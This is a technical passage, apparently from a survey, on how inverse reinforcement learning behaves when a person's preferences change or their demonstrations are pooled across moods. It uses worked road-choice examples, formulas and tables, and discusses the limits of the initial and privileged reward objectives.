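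Noise alone would make erratic people harder to predict, so a higher error rate doesn't demonstrate change. A more informative test trained networks on one session each and tracked their errors in later sessions. For the 153 least steady participants, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The trend was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for the second. If these people had been erratic but had fixed weights and a fixed β, the error rate would have been high from the start and stayed at the same level.

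Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons. They don't estimate what fraction of the changed answers reflected a real change of mind. Their study lasted two weeks at most, so it could have missed slower changes.

### Switching between rounds of a game

Other evidence comes from the public goods game, in which players make a new decision every round. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally. Suppose four players receive 20 each, and every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. Contributing a unit then raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one player keeps their 20 while the others contribute everything,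 that player ends up with 20 + 24 = 44.

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. They grouped the players by the shape of their contributions over time, then applied a form of IRL in which a player has several hidden intentions, each with its own reward function, and can switch between them from one round to the next. They settled on two intentions, one cooperative and one selfish.

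Some players kept the same intention for almost the whole game, either contributing steadily or never contributing. Another 628 of the 2,938 players (21.4%), called Switchers, changed intention with a probability of 39–48% per round. Their share fell from 41% in the 7-round games to 34% in the 10-round games, 10% in the 20-round games and zero in the 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players are uncertain at first and settle on a strategy with experience. The decline could also reflect other differences between the experiments. For example, only the 20-round set includes games with an experimental intervention, such as a chance to punish other players.

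The Switchers' reward functions may not have changed. If the probability of switching is 50%, the intention in one round gives no information about the intention in the next. A player with one fixed reward who chooses at random between contributing and holding back would then produce the same kind of record. Hausladen and colleagues reject the explanation that the behaviour is noise and describe it as continuous experimentation. But a switching rate of 39–48% is close enough to 50% that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

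The evidence for a second reward function is also mixed. Adding a second function improved the prediction of held-out decisions more than adding any later one did. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, by 75.2. By the usual convention a lower score is better, so this criterion favours a single reward function.

A different group of players in the 10-round games looks more like a case of lasting change. They contributed nearly everything at first, then suddenly stopped and rarely contributed again. They stopped in different rounds, so they weren't simply planning to stop near the end. But a player with a fixed reward could behave the same way by following the rule "cooperate until someone lets the group down, then never again". Such a player would stop because of what they had learned about the others.

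### Taxi drivers month by month

Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, applied IRL to real work over a longer period. They used GPS data from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, to study how drivers decide where to look for passengers. Each state was one of 1,158 map squares during one of the day's 288 five-minute periods. The driver could stay in the square or move to one of the eight around it.

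Four of the reward's ten features described the driver's own routine, such as the distance from home, and the other six described the area, such as the number of pickups, the average trip time and the traffic. The researchers used a method related to maximum-entropy IRL that doesn't require the transition function. They fitted a separate w for each driver in each month, whereas the Pittsburgh study fitted one w to all drivers.

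They began with the 3,000 highest earners in each month, 2,151 of whom appeared in both July and December 2016. They then selected two groups from these drivers, the 200 whose hourly earnings had risen most and 200 whose earnings had barely changed. They tested whether each group's average weight for each feature differed from its July average.

Among the drivers with rising earnings, no weight changed significantly over gaps of less than three months. Over longer gaps, the weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed, but the four weights on personal routine did not. None of the ten weights changed significantly for drivers with steady earnings.

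The follow-up by Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DHPA*, added the 200 drivers whose earnings had fallen most. Most of this group's weights on area features changed, as did one or two of its weights on personal routine. It also applied a stricter test to the drivers with rising earnings, to allow for the number of comparisons. The changes for pickups and traffic remained significant, but the change for trip time did not.

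This correction covered only six tests, on three features that had already stood out in the same data. The original search covered ten features over five months, or 50 tests. At the 5% significance level, 50 tests produce two or three false positives on average if nothing has changed. The evidence for the two remaining changes is therefore weaker than the corrected result suggests.

A steady group average can also hide changes in individuals. In the group with steady earnings, about half the drivers increased their weight on any one feature and about half reduced it. Pan and colleagues interpret this as stability, but the proportions would have been the same if half the drivers had increased their weight by a large amount and half had reduced it by a large amount.

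Where weights did change, it was probably because drivers' knowledge had changed. Pan and colleagues suggest that drivers with rising earnings learned where to find passengers and light traffic. Most of them (62%) put less weight on the number of pickups, possibly because the busiest areas are also crowded and slow. These drivers may have wanted to earn as much as possible in both July and December and changed only their beliefs about how to do it.

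The results suggest that this kind of slow drift may not affect a few weeks of data, at least for experienced drivers. They don't rule out faster changes, because each monthly w combines rushed mornings with quiet Sundays. A driver who alternates between the two in the same way every month would appear stable.

### Does choosing change the chooser?

Demonstrations may change what the person wants. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. If they were right, choosing a scenic road slightly changes a driver's reward function.

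In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that fixed preferences could produce the same result if the ratings were noisy. Suppose a person values one painting at 6 and another at 4, and each rating is one point too high or too low with equal probability. A quarter of the time, both paintings receive a 5, and the experimenter offers them as an equal pair. The person picks the painting they value at 6, which reveals a preference they already had. In the second round, the ratings average 6 and 4, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2 even though the person's preferences have stayed the same.

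One remedy is a control group that gives both ratings before making the choice. In the painting example, this group would show the same gap of 2, even though the choice came too late to cause it. Only a larger gap in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second would indicate a change of preference.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the mathematical result behind the objection holds in a particular setting but not in general. They also point out that the effect appears in blind-choice experiments, where people choose without knowing which option is which, so their choice can't reveal an existing preference.

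Other experimenters asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs so that the rejected face appeared to be the chosen one. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They later chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. Noise around a fixed preference would not produce this shift towards the rejected faces.

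In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of studies designed to avoid the problem that Chen and Risen had identified, and concluded that making a choice does change people's preferences.

For IRL, the effect probably matters most when the person has no firm preference, since Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences mainly when the initial ones are weak or uncertain. A commuter who is late for work is unlikely to develop a taste for scenery after one slow trip. But a newcomer deciding between two similar roads might come to prefer whichever one they took first, and the observer would then be recording a preference that was still forming.

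### One larger reward function

A critic could accept all this evidence and still say that the reward is fixed. If the cognitive state is part of the environment state, one function covers every case:

R((s, θ), a) = R_θ(s, a)

For the driver at the junction, this function has six values, one for each road in each cognitive state. These values are the same on Monday and Sunday, but θ changes, just as the traffic does.

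Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this claim. Once someone has chosen a rule for scoring complete paths, including the cognitive states along them, there is always an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function that ranks policies the same way. In their construction, each enlarged environment state contains the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the full score.

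This construction does little to help an observer. With 100 environment states and two cognitive states, there are 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible ten-step histories, even without counting actions. Hardly any would occur twice in a set of demonstrations, so the observer would have almost no repeated choices from which to infer the reward.

The simpler version, which adds only the current θ, works if the record contains θ or a measurable substitute, such as the hours since a driver's last break. Otherwise, a standard method has to fit R(s, a), which has three values at the junction, while the function that includes θ has six. That larger function may well stay the same over time, but the method does not estimate it.

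Knowing θ would still leave open Carroll and colleagues' question of which reward function a machine should serve. Suppose a navigation app can play music that relaxes a hurried driver, and then send them along the scenic road. The obvious way to use the larger function is to score each action by the driver's cognitive state at that moment:

total reward = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

The scenic road earns 4 by this rule, as much as the motorway would have earned without the music, but 0 by the standards of the driver who set out in a hurry. Both numbers come from the same fixed function, which provides no reason to prefer one over the other. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring by the current cognitive state is only one of several possible rules, and that it can reward a machine for changing the person. An observer who only wants to predict the driver's next trip doesn't need to choose a rule,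 but the app's designer does.

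## What does a standard method learn when the reward changed?

Suppose an observer records a driver who is sometimes in a hurry and sometimes relaxed, and puts all the trips into one dataset without noting which were which. The trips in this dataset are pooled demonstrations. The share α_k is the fraction of them that came from cognitive state k, and the mixed reward is the single reward function that a standard method learns from the whole pool. The mixed reward is close to the average of the driver's two rewards, weighted by the shares, when those two rewards are similar, but it can describe preferences the driver never has when they are very different.

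Maximum-entropy IRL averages the driver's behaviour, then looks for one set of weights that would produce that average. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, called the assumption of a single reward "hard to be met in practice", and Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object that a single reward conflates several objectives. For the standard methods, we can calculate what this conflation produces.

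### Matching the average trip

The maximum-entropy likelihood reaches its peak where the model's feature expectations equal the average features in the demonstrations. Let μ_k be the driver's feature expectations in cognitive state k, and μ(w) those of a model with weights w. In a large pool, a fraction α_k of the trips has average features μ_k, so the average over the whole pool is the sum of α_k μ_k. The learned weights ŵ therefore satisfy

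μ(ŵ) = Σ_k α_k μ_k

This holds whether or not any single set of weights produced the trips. Gleave and Toyer derive the same matching condition for environments with random transitions, and their derivation uses the demonstrations only through averages over a distribution of trajectories. Their proof requires the transitions in the demonstrations to follow the environment's probabilities, which they still do if the driver's mood changes but the roads stay the same.

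*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to very large groups of interacting agents. Its method selects the policy with the most causal entropy among those that match the expert's features. It averages the features over a long stretch of time instead of over separate trips, so in that setting α_k would be the fraction of time the expert spends in cognitive state k.

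A second form of the result measures how badly the model fits each cognitive state. Let P_k(ζ) be the probability that the driver takes path ζ in cognitive state k, and P_w(ζ) the model's probability for the same path. The expected log-likelihood per trip is

Σ_k α_k Σ_ζ P_k(ζ) log P_w(ζ) = −Σ_k α_k H(P_k) − Σ_k α_k KL(P_k ‖ P_w)

where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P_k ‖ P_w) = Σ_ζ P_k(ζ) log [P_k(ζ) / P_w(ζ)]

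The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities for that cognitive state are exactly right, and positive otherwise. The entropies don't depend on w, so maximising the likelihood means choosing the w that minimises Σ_k α_k KL(P_k ‖ P_w).

If the model gives almost no probability to a path that the driver often takes in one cognitive state, that path adds a great deal to this sum. So the best fit tends to give some probability to everything the driver does often in any cognitive state with a substantial share.

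The sum also splits into two parts. If P̄ = Σ_k α_k P_k is the distribution of paths in the pool, then

Σ_k α_k KL(P_k ‖ P_w) = Σ_k α_k KL(P_k ‖ P̄) + KL(P̄ ‖ P_w)

The first part on the right is the loss from not knowing the cognitive state. The weights affect only the second part, which compares the model with the pooled frequencies.

### Equal numbers of hurried and relaxed trips

In the road example, the hurried driver has weights (4, 0) and takes the motorway, the ordinary road and the scenic road with probabilities 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The relaxed driver has weights (0, 4) and the same probabilities in reverse order. If half the trips come from each cognitive state, the pooled proportions are 0.367, 0.265 and 0.367, and the average trip has a value of 0.566 for both speed and scenery.

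The average of the true weights is (2, 2), which gives the three roads rewards of 2, 3 and 2. Boltzmann choice with those rewards would put 58% of the trips on the ordinary road, and each feature would average 0.644 per trip. The average in the record is only 0.566, so the gradient is −0.078 for both weights and the fit lowers them. At (0, 0) the model's average is 0.583, still above the record, so the weights keep falling until the averages match at about (−0.65, −0.65).

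A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The pool is symmetric, so both weights have the same value w and the roads have rewards of w, 1.5w and w. Under Boltzmann choice, the log ratio of ordinary-road trips to motorway trips equals the difference between their rewards, 0.5w. The log ratio in the pool is log(0.265/0.367) = −0.325, so w = −0.65.

The driver doesn't dislike speed or scenery in either cognitive state, but these weights, taken literally, describe someone who dislikes both. The mixed reward gives the roads values of −0.65, −0.98 and −0.65, so the ordinary road comes last, although it is second best in both cognitive states and has the highest average reward. The ordinary road has the highest total of speed and scenery, so if the two weights are equal, they must be negative to make it the least popular choice.

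The divergence shows how several candidate weights compare on the same pool:

| Weights | Motorway, ordinary, scenic | Average divergence from the two cognitive states |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, (−0.65, −0.65) | 0.367, 0.265, 0.367 | 0.443 |
| All zero, (0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.454 |
| Average of the true weights, (2, 2) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.641 |
| Hurried, (4, 0) | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | 1.416 |

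The learned weights reproduce the pooled proportions exactly, because two weights can fit any positive proportions among these three roads. Their remaining divergence of 0.443 comes entirely from the missing information about the cognitive state. A model given that state would assign the road taken about 1.56 times as much probability, on a geometric average.

The all-zero reward does almost as well as the learned one. This driver has strong preferences on every trip, but they nearly cancel when the trips are pooled, so the pooled record resembles that of someone who picks roads at random.

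### Unequal shares and smaller changes

The distortion depends on each reward's share of the data and on how much the rewards differ. The first two rows below use the same two cognitive states in different proportions, and the third uses two sets of weights that differ only slightly.

| Pool | Average of the true weights | Learned weights | Average true rewards of the roads | Learned rewards of the roads |
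|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (4, 0), 50% (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (−0.65, −0.65) | 2, 3, 2 | −0.65, −0.98, −0.65 |
| 80% (4, 0), 20% (0, 4) | (3.2, 0.8) | (0.42, −0.90) | 3.2, 3, 0.8 | 0.42, −0.36, −0.90 |
| 50% (1.2, 0.8), 50% (0.8, 1.2) | (1, 1) | (0.96, 0.96) | 1, 1.5, 1 | 0.96, 1.44, 0.96 |

With 80% hurried trips, the learned reward ranks the roads in the same order as the average reward, but its weights are still misleading. The driver's weight on scenery is 0 when hurried and 4 when relaxed, but the learned weight is −0.90. The ordinary road is again the cause. Under the average reward, it is almost as good as the motorway and would get 43% of trips, but the driver takes it on 26.5%, whether hurried or relaxed. To match this, the fit has to widen the gap in reward between the two roads. A negative weight on scenery helps because the ordinary road has scenery and the motorway has none.

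The ranking also depends on the share of hurried trips in the pool. The mixed reward puts the ordinary road last when that share is between about 36% and 64%. Two observers who recorded the same driver, one in a busy month and one in a quiet month, could therefore learn different rankings of the same roads, even if the driver's rewards for hurried and unhurried trips never changed.

In the third row, the learned weights nearly equal the average. Both versions of this driver like speed and scenery, and both rank the ordinary road first. Pooling them introduces an error of only 0.04 per weight.

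### Why small changes nearly average

Boltzmann choice turns rewards into probabilities through an exponential, so averaging rewards is not the same as averaging probabilities. Averaging the rewards of two equally common cognitive states gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the driver's choice probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the motorway, the square root of 0.721 × 0.013 is about 0.098, while the ordinary road stays at 0.265. After rescaling, the driver takes the ordinary road on 58% of trips.

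Pooling takes the arithmetic mean, which gives the motorway 0.367. A probability near zero in one cognitive state almost eliminates a road from the geometric mean, but only halves its arithmetic mean. Averaging the rewards therefore favours a road that the driver finds fairly good in every cognitive state, while pooling the trips favours one that is excellent half the time. The average reward would be the best fit if the method minimised the divergences in the opposite direction, KL(P_w ‖ P_k).

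The arithmetic and geometric means are nearly equal when the probabilities are similar. In the small-change example, the driver takes the motorway with probability 0.331 in one cognitive state and 0.222 in the other, so the arithmetic mean is 0.277 and the geometric mean is 0.271.

For the road example the size of the error has a simple formula. Suppose half the trips come from a driver with weights (m + d, m − d) and half from one with (m − d, m + d), so that m is the average weight and d is how far each cognitive state departs from it. Both cognitive states have the same sum of exponentials. The pooled ratio of motorway to ordinary road is therefore e^m × cosh d / e^(1.5m), where cosh d is the average of e^d and e^(−d). A single reward with equal weights w produces the ratio e^(−0.5w). Setting the two equal gives

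w = m − 2 log cosh d

When d is small, 2 log cosh d is close to d². In the third row of the table d is 0.2, and the learned weight falls short of the average by 0.04. Doubling d to 0.4 roughly quadruples the shortfall, to about 0.16. The same pattern holds for other features and shares. The departures from the average weights cancel once each is multiplied by its share, so they have no first-order effect on the average features. The remaining effect comes from the curvature of the relationship between weights and behaviour, and it is small when the weights are close together.

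When d is large, the shortfall grows about twice as fast as d. For drivers who care about only one feature at a time, with weights such as (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average weight m equals d, so the shortfall eventually exceeds m as d grows. The two are equal when the weights are about (2.44, 0) and (0, 2.44), and the method then learns (0, 0). If the preferences are stronger than that, it learns negative weights.

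Whether a change counts as small also depends on how random the driver's choices are. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, and the observer knew this, the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) would give similar choice probabilities in both moods. The method would learn weights of roughly (1.60, 1.60), much closer to the average of (2, 2). The more consistently a person acts on each of their rewards, the further the mixed reward can be from the average.

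### When every observed choice must be optimal

The condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* does not allow for random mistakes, so consider a driver who makes none. They always take the motorway when in a hurry and the scenic road when relaxed. If half the trips are hurried and half are relaxed, the pooled policy at the junction chooses each road with probability one half.

A randomised policy is optimal only if every action it uses is among the best available. The motorway and the scenic road must therefore have equal reward, so both weights equal some value w. The ordinary road must be no better than either, so w ≥ 0.75w + 0.75w = 1.5w, which is true only if w is zero or negative. If the designer also requires non-negative weights, assuming that nobody dislikes speed or scenery in itself, the only solution left is the all-zero reward.

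Neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) makes the two roads tie, so the pooled data rule out both of the driver's true rewards.

The same tie would result however rare scenic trips are. Even one in a thousand would force it, provided the observer treated that trip as part of the policy and not as an error, but maximum-entropy IRL would give the trip only a thousandth of the total weight.

Ng and Russell's linear program, which favours rewards that make the second-best action much worse than the best, doesn't help either. With two roads tied for best, that difference is zero whatever the rewards are, so the penalty on non-zero rewards makes them all zero. The Brown University version counts the losses from all the other actions. Under the same settings as before, it gives the motorway and the scenic road rewards of 0 and the ordinary road a reward of −4, so the driver's second choice in both cognitive states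 again comes last.

Maximum-entropy IRL has no finite solution for this driver, because the ordinary road never appears in the demonstrations and more negative weights always improve the fit.

The apprenticeship algorithm of Abbeel and Ng has an easier task, since it only has to match average features. If it starts from the scenic road, it again ends with a mixture of the three roads for the original driver, who does make mistakes, this time in the pooled proportions. The last weights it tries are about (0.71, 0.71), the same as for the driver who was always in a hurry. These have the opposite sign from the maximum-entropy weights, although both methods match the same averages and end with the same behaviour.

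### How well does the learned policy perform?

The mixed reward can be far from both of the driver's rewards, but the usual performance guarantee for matched features still holds in a weaker form. Multiplying both sides of the matching condition by the weights w_k of one cognitive state gives

w_k · μ(ŵ) = Σ_j α_j (w_k · μ_j)

The left side is the fitted policy's expected return under the reward of cognitive state k. The right side is the average return of all the demonstrations under the same reward. The two are equal for every cognitive state, and for any other weights on the same features. Ziebart and colleagues state the guarantee for one unknown set of weights, but the equation holds even if those weights change from trip to trip.

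Under the hurried reward, the hurried trips average 3.68 and the relaxed trips average 0.85. With equal shares of each, the pool averages 2.27, which is also the fitted policy's score. The guarantee is therefore relative to this pooled average, but a passenger in a hurry would care how the policy compares with the hurried trips' average of 3.68.

| Behaviour | Score under the hurried reward | Score under the relaxed reward |
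|---|---|---|
| Driver's own trips in that cognitive state | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Fitted policy | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Always the ordinary road | 3 | 3 |
| Always the motorway | 4 | 0 |

A policy that always took the ordinary road would do better than the fitted policy under both rewards. The fitted policy copies the driver's mixture of roads but doesn't match each road to the situation it suits, so it often takes the scenic road when the driver is in a hurry and the motorway on a day off.

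The guarantee also covers only the fitted, randomised policy, not a program that maximises the mixed reward. In the pool with equal shares, the motorway and the scenic road tie for the highest mixed reward, so such a program might always take the motorway. In the pool with 80% hurried trips, the motorway alone has the highest mixed reward, so the program always takes it. The program then scores 4 under the hurried reward and 0 under the relaxed one, while the fitted policy scores 3.12 and 1.42.

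This difference matters for one use that Ziebart and colleagues suggest, in which a navigation service could personalise its route recommendations by passively observing a single user. If the service recorded a user who was in a hurry on 80% of trips and then recommended the road with the highest learned reward, it would also recommend the motorway on the 20% of trips when the user was not in a hurry.

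The equation assumes that each state-specific reward is a weighted sum of the features that the method matches. Abbeel and Ng show that if a reward departs somewhat from such a sum, the learner's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest departure. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer applies when a neural network computes the reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice. A learner that fits such a reward to pooled data may still imitate the average trip, but the argument above doesn't guarantee that it scores as well as that trip under each state-specific reward.

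A change in the demonstrator's reward does less harm to predictions than to recommendations. Gleave and Toyer describe a justification for maximum entropy that concerns behaviour alone. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those with the observed averages, predicting with the highest-entropy one minimises the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. This argument holds even if there is no single reward. In the road example, a traffic planner can use the mixed reward to predict without error how many trips each road will get, as long as the roads and the shares of hurried and relaxed trips stay the same.

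### Trips with several decisions

When the driver's mood lasts for a whole trip, the average features of the pool still follow the shares, as they do in Abbeel and Ng's mixtures of policies. The probabilities of individual actions do not follow the shares in the same way. The hurried driver and the relaxed driver go to different places, so the trips that pass through a given place are not a representative sample of the pool. Let d_k(s) be the expected number of visits to environment state s on a trip in cognitive state k, with later visits discounted as usual, and let π_k be the driver's policy in that cognitive state. Dividing the expected number of times that the driver takes action a in s by the expected number of visits to s gives the pooled policy:

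π̄(a | s) = Σ_k α_k d_k(s) π_k(a | s) / Σ_k α_k d_k(s)

Each cognitive state has a weight of α_k d_k(s), its share of trips multiplied by how often the driver visits place s in that state. A cognitive state in which the driver makes longer trips, or circles back to the same junction, gets more weight than its share of trips would suggest.

Suppose each of the three roads has a café halfway along, and stopping has the same value on all of them. The hurried driver stops 10% of the time and the relaxed driver 60%, whichever road they are on. The cafés add the same amount to the value of every road, so the choice at the first junction stays as before. With equal shares, the pool looks like this:

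| Road | Hurried share of its traffic | Trips that stop at the café |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 98.2% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Scenic | 1.8% | 59.1% |

The driver's interest in coffee never depends on the road, but it appears to in the pooled record. If the reward has one feature for stopping at any café, maximum-entropy IRL matches the overall stopping rate of 35% with a weight of −0.62. The model then predicts a rate of 35% everywhere, which is correct only on the ordinary road. If the designer gives each café its own feature, the method fits all three rates, with weights of −2.10 on the motorway, −0.62 on the ordinary road and 0.37 on the scenic road. However, it explains the different rates by differences between the cafés, when they are actually due to the driver's mood.

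The one-feature model leaves a misfit that could help an observer detect the mixture. The model with separate features fits these rates perfectly, but its learned reward misrepresents the change of mood as a property of the roads.

The formula also covers a driver whose cognitive state changes during a trip, if α_k d_k(s) is taken as the discounted number of visits to s while the driver is in cognitive state k. Discounting gives more weight to the cognitive states that come first. Gleave and Toyer show that discounted maximum-causal-entropy IRL corresponds to a likelihood that weights the log probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a choice made after ten steps has about 35% of the weight of the first. If fatigue always sets in late, the mixed reward mostly reflects the rested driver, even on trips where the driver is tired half the time.

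### Fits to agents that switch goals

Sheng and colleagues tested single-reward methods on a simulated agent that moved on a 5 × 5 grid and changed its goal partway through. The agent followed one policy to head for a target in one corner, then could switch to another in which it gave up and headed for the opposite corner. Each time it met a barrier, a hidden frustration counter rose by one and made a switch more likely. The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and measured how far each method's learned values were from the true values under each goal.

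Maximum-causal-entropy IRL had an error of 5.32 for the target and 6.67 for giving up. Inverse action-value iteration, a single-reward method that also assumes Boltzmann choice but solves for the reward directly, had errors of 2.06 and 6.74, so it recovered the first goal fairly well and largely missed the second. Sheng and colleagues' own model, which learns two rewards, had errors of 2.40 and 5.60. They write that their model had the lowest error for both goals, but in their table inverse action-value iteration had a lower error for the target.

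Both single-reward methods used the same trajectories, so the difference in their results for the target comes from the methods. An observer who ran only one of them could conclude that the agent mostly wanted to reach the target, or could get a reward that fit neither goal.

Results from real animals are harder to interpret because nobody knows the animals' true rewards. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) studied thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes and one water port. They selected 200 similar trajectories, fitted their models to 160 and kept the other 40 for testing. Their own model, which lets the reward vary from second to second, assigned the highest reward to the water port at the start of a trip and to the mouse's home after about six seconds.

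Ziebart's maximum-entropy method and a neural-network version of it, each with a fixed reward, predicted the held-out trajectories much less well. The pooled policy suggests that this is because a mouse travels the corridors from home to water and later back, while a fixed reward gives water and home the same values in both directions. Fitting both directions at each node with those values makes much of a purposeful round trip look like random movement.

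The mice's wants may not have changed as much as this suggests. Sheng and colleagues, who used the same recordings, point out that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that was just as thirsty after its first drink would still have had a reason to leave, because the port could not deliver more water for a while. In that case, the missing variable is whether the port can deliver water, which is part of the environment state. A fixed-reward method that observes only the mouse's position pools the trips before and after the drink, so it learns the same mixed reward whether the mouse stopped being thirsty or the port stopped delivering water.

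## Why is the mixed reward hard to analyse?

The driver with two moods was easy to analyse because we knew both reward functions, the shares and β from the start. An observer with a real record knows none of these. In an appendix on which goals existing methods would serve if people change, Carroll and colleagues expect the reward learned from such a record to combine cognitive states in "unstructured and conflicting ways". For some methods the combination follows a known rule, but that rule changes with the kind of feedback and doesn't depend on what matters most to the person.

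### When the learned reward belongs to one cognitive state

The model behind this comparison is the Markov decision process with a cognitive state θ. Its full name is the dynamic reward Markov decision process, and it has no built-in goal. A path has no single return until someone decides which reward function scores each step, and Carroll and colleagues call such a decision an objective. Two of their objectives matter here:

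initial reward = Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ)

privileged reward = Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ)

Here θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state, and θ* is a cognitive state the designer has picked as the right one to serve.

If giving demonstrations does not change the person's cognitive state, IRL followed by optimisation roughly resembles the initial-reward objective. Every demonstration reflects θ₀, so the method learns R_θ₀ and the machine optimises the reward the person had during the recording. Kanwal and Tran describe this as giving authority to early preferences.

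Serving the initial reward has its own problems. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. But the learned reward at least has a clear meaning, since it describes what the user wanted at a particular time.

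The condition fails if a driver grows fond of a road by choosing it, or relaxes because the weekend has come. In both cases the demonstrations no longer all reflect θ₀. The learned reward could still have a clear meaning if the environment state revealed the cognitive state, as the driver's diary might. Pooled demonstrations lack this information, so the method has to assign a single value to situations that the driver evaluates differently depending on the cognitive state.

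### Why a fixed mixture is a privileged reward

The method produces a single mixed reward function, so a machine that optimises it applies the same reward values at every step, whatever the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues therefore class any fixed mixture as a privileged reward, although nobody chose it for its merits.

The mixed reward may also not match any cognitive state the person could be in. Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state reachable if it might occur under some policy available to the machine. The driver's two moods are reachable, but no traffic jam or piece of music will produce a driver with weights (−0.65, −0.65), who dislikes both speed and scenery. A designer can ask a person in a reachable state whether the reward for that state is accurate, but nobody can confirm or correct the mixed reward this way.

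A machine that optimises a fixed reward can still change a person's cognitive state, even though its score doesn't depend on the person's current state. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. A machine assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he will hate the life. If the assistant optimises Derek's initial reward, it encourages him to become a poet and remain one, because his earlier self valued that outcome. This changes his cognitive state as a side effect and leaves him with an experienced reward of −10 at every step.

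The same can happen with any fixed reward, including a mixture. Carroll and colleagues accept that a privileged reward causes no trouble if it encodes the right trade-off between a person's cognitive states, but they consider it unlikely that a mixture would do so by accident. When the state-specific rewards are close together, as with the driver whose two sets of weights were (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the mixture is close to their average and may be a reasonable compromise. Their argument is stronger when the rewards differ greatly.

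### Shares count trips, not stakes

The share α measures how much of the record came from each cognitive state. It depends on when the observer was recording and need not reflect how much was at stake. If a dashboard camera runs only on weekday mornings, most of the weight will fall on the driver's hurried state, even if the driver enjoys weekend trips most.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value by reading about it and 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units, but four out of five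 users say they don't want to read about it.

The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose the driver is relaxed on 90% of trips and faces an emergency on the other 10%, when each unit of speed is worth 40. The average value over all trips is 4 for the motorway, 5.7 for the ordinary road and 3.6 for the scenic road. But the driver takes the motorway on 11% of trips, the ordinary road on 24% and the scenic road on 65%. The mixed reward follows these frequencies, so it ranks the scenic road first and the motorway last.

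Making speed more valuable in emergencies can change the average reward a lot while barely changing the record. If speed were worth 400 in an emergency, the motorway would have the highest average reward by a wide margin, at 40. But the proportions in the record would change by less than one trip in 100,000, because the driver already takes the motorway on practically every emergency trip.

A machine can also change the shares. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system that shapes people's preferences helps generate its own training signal. If a navigation app relaxes its users, later recordings will contain more relaxed trips, and a model retrained on them will give more weight to scenery.

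### Rewards without a common unit

Even an observer who knew which trips were hurried would struggle to combine the two rewards. In the Boltzmann model, choices depend on the reward multiplied by β, which is lower when the person chooses more randomly. Since β may differ between cognitive states, the two rewards inferred from those choices may be on different scales.

Suppose the relaxed driver's weights are (0, 8), but β is 0.5 because a relaxed driver is less attentive. The record is the same as with weights (0, 4) and β = 1, but the average weights are (2, 4) instead of (2, 2). The average rewards of the three roads are therefore 2, 4.5 and 4 instead of 2, 3 and 2, which makes the scenic road worth twice as much as the motorway instead of the same. Because both cases produce the same record, we cannot tell from any amount of driving data which average is right.

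Adding a constant to the reward causes a similar problem. If every road's reward rises by 10 when the driver is relaxed, the driver still chooses the same roads, but the change can affect what an app does if it is able to relax the driver. Suppose the app scores each trip using the reward for the driver's cognitive state at the time. A relaxed trip on the scenic road now earns 14, while a hurried trip on the motorway still earns 4. The app would then play relaxing music before every trip because of a constant that can't be inferred from the driver's choice of road.

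Carroll and colleagues note that adding up rewards scored in different cognitive states depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of their good at each moment. The second is that scores from a person's different "selves" are comparable. Justifying this is like the old problem of comparing one person's happiness with another's. Asking for ratings doesn't solve it, since a person's 80 out of 100 when tired may not mean the same as their 80 when rested.

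### Comparisons and demonstrations can disagree

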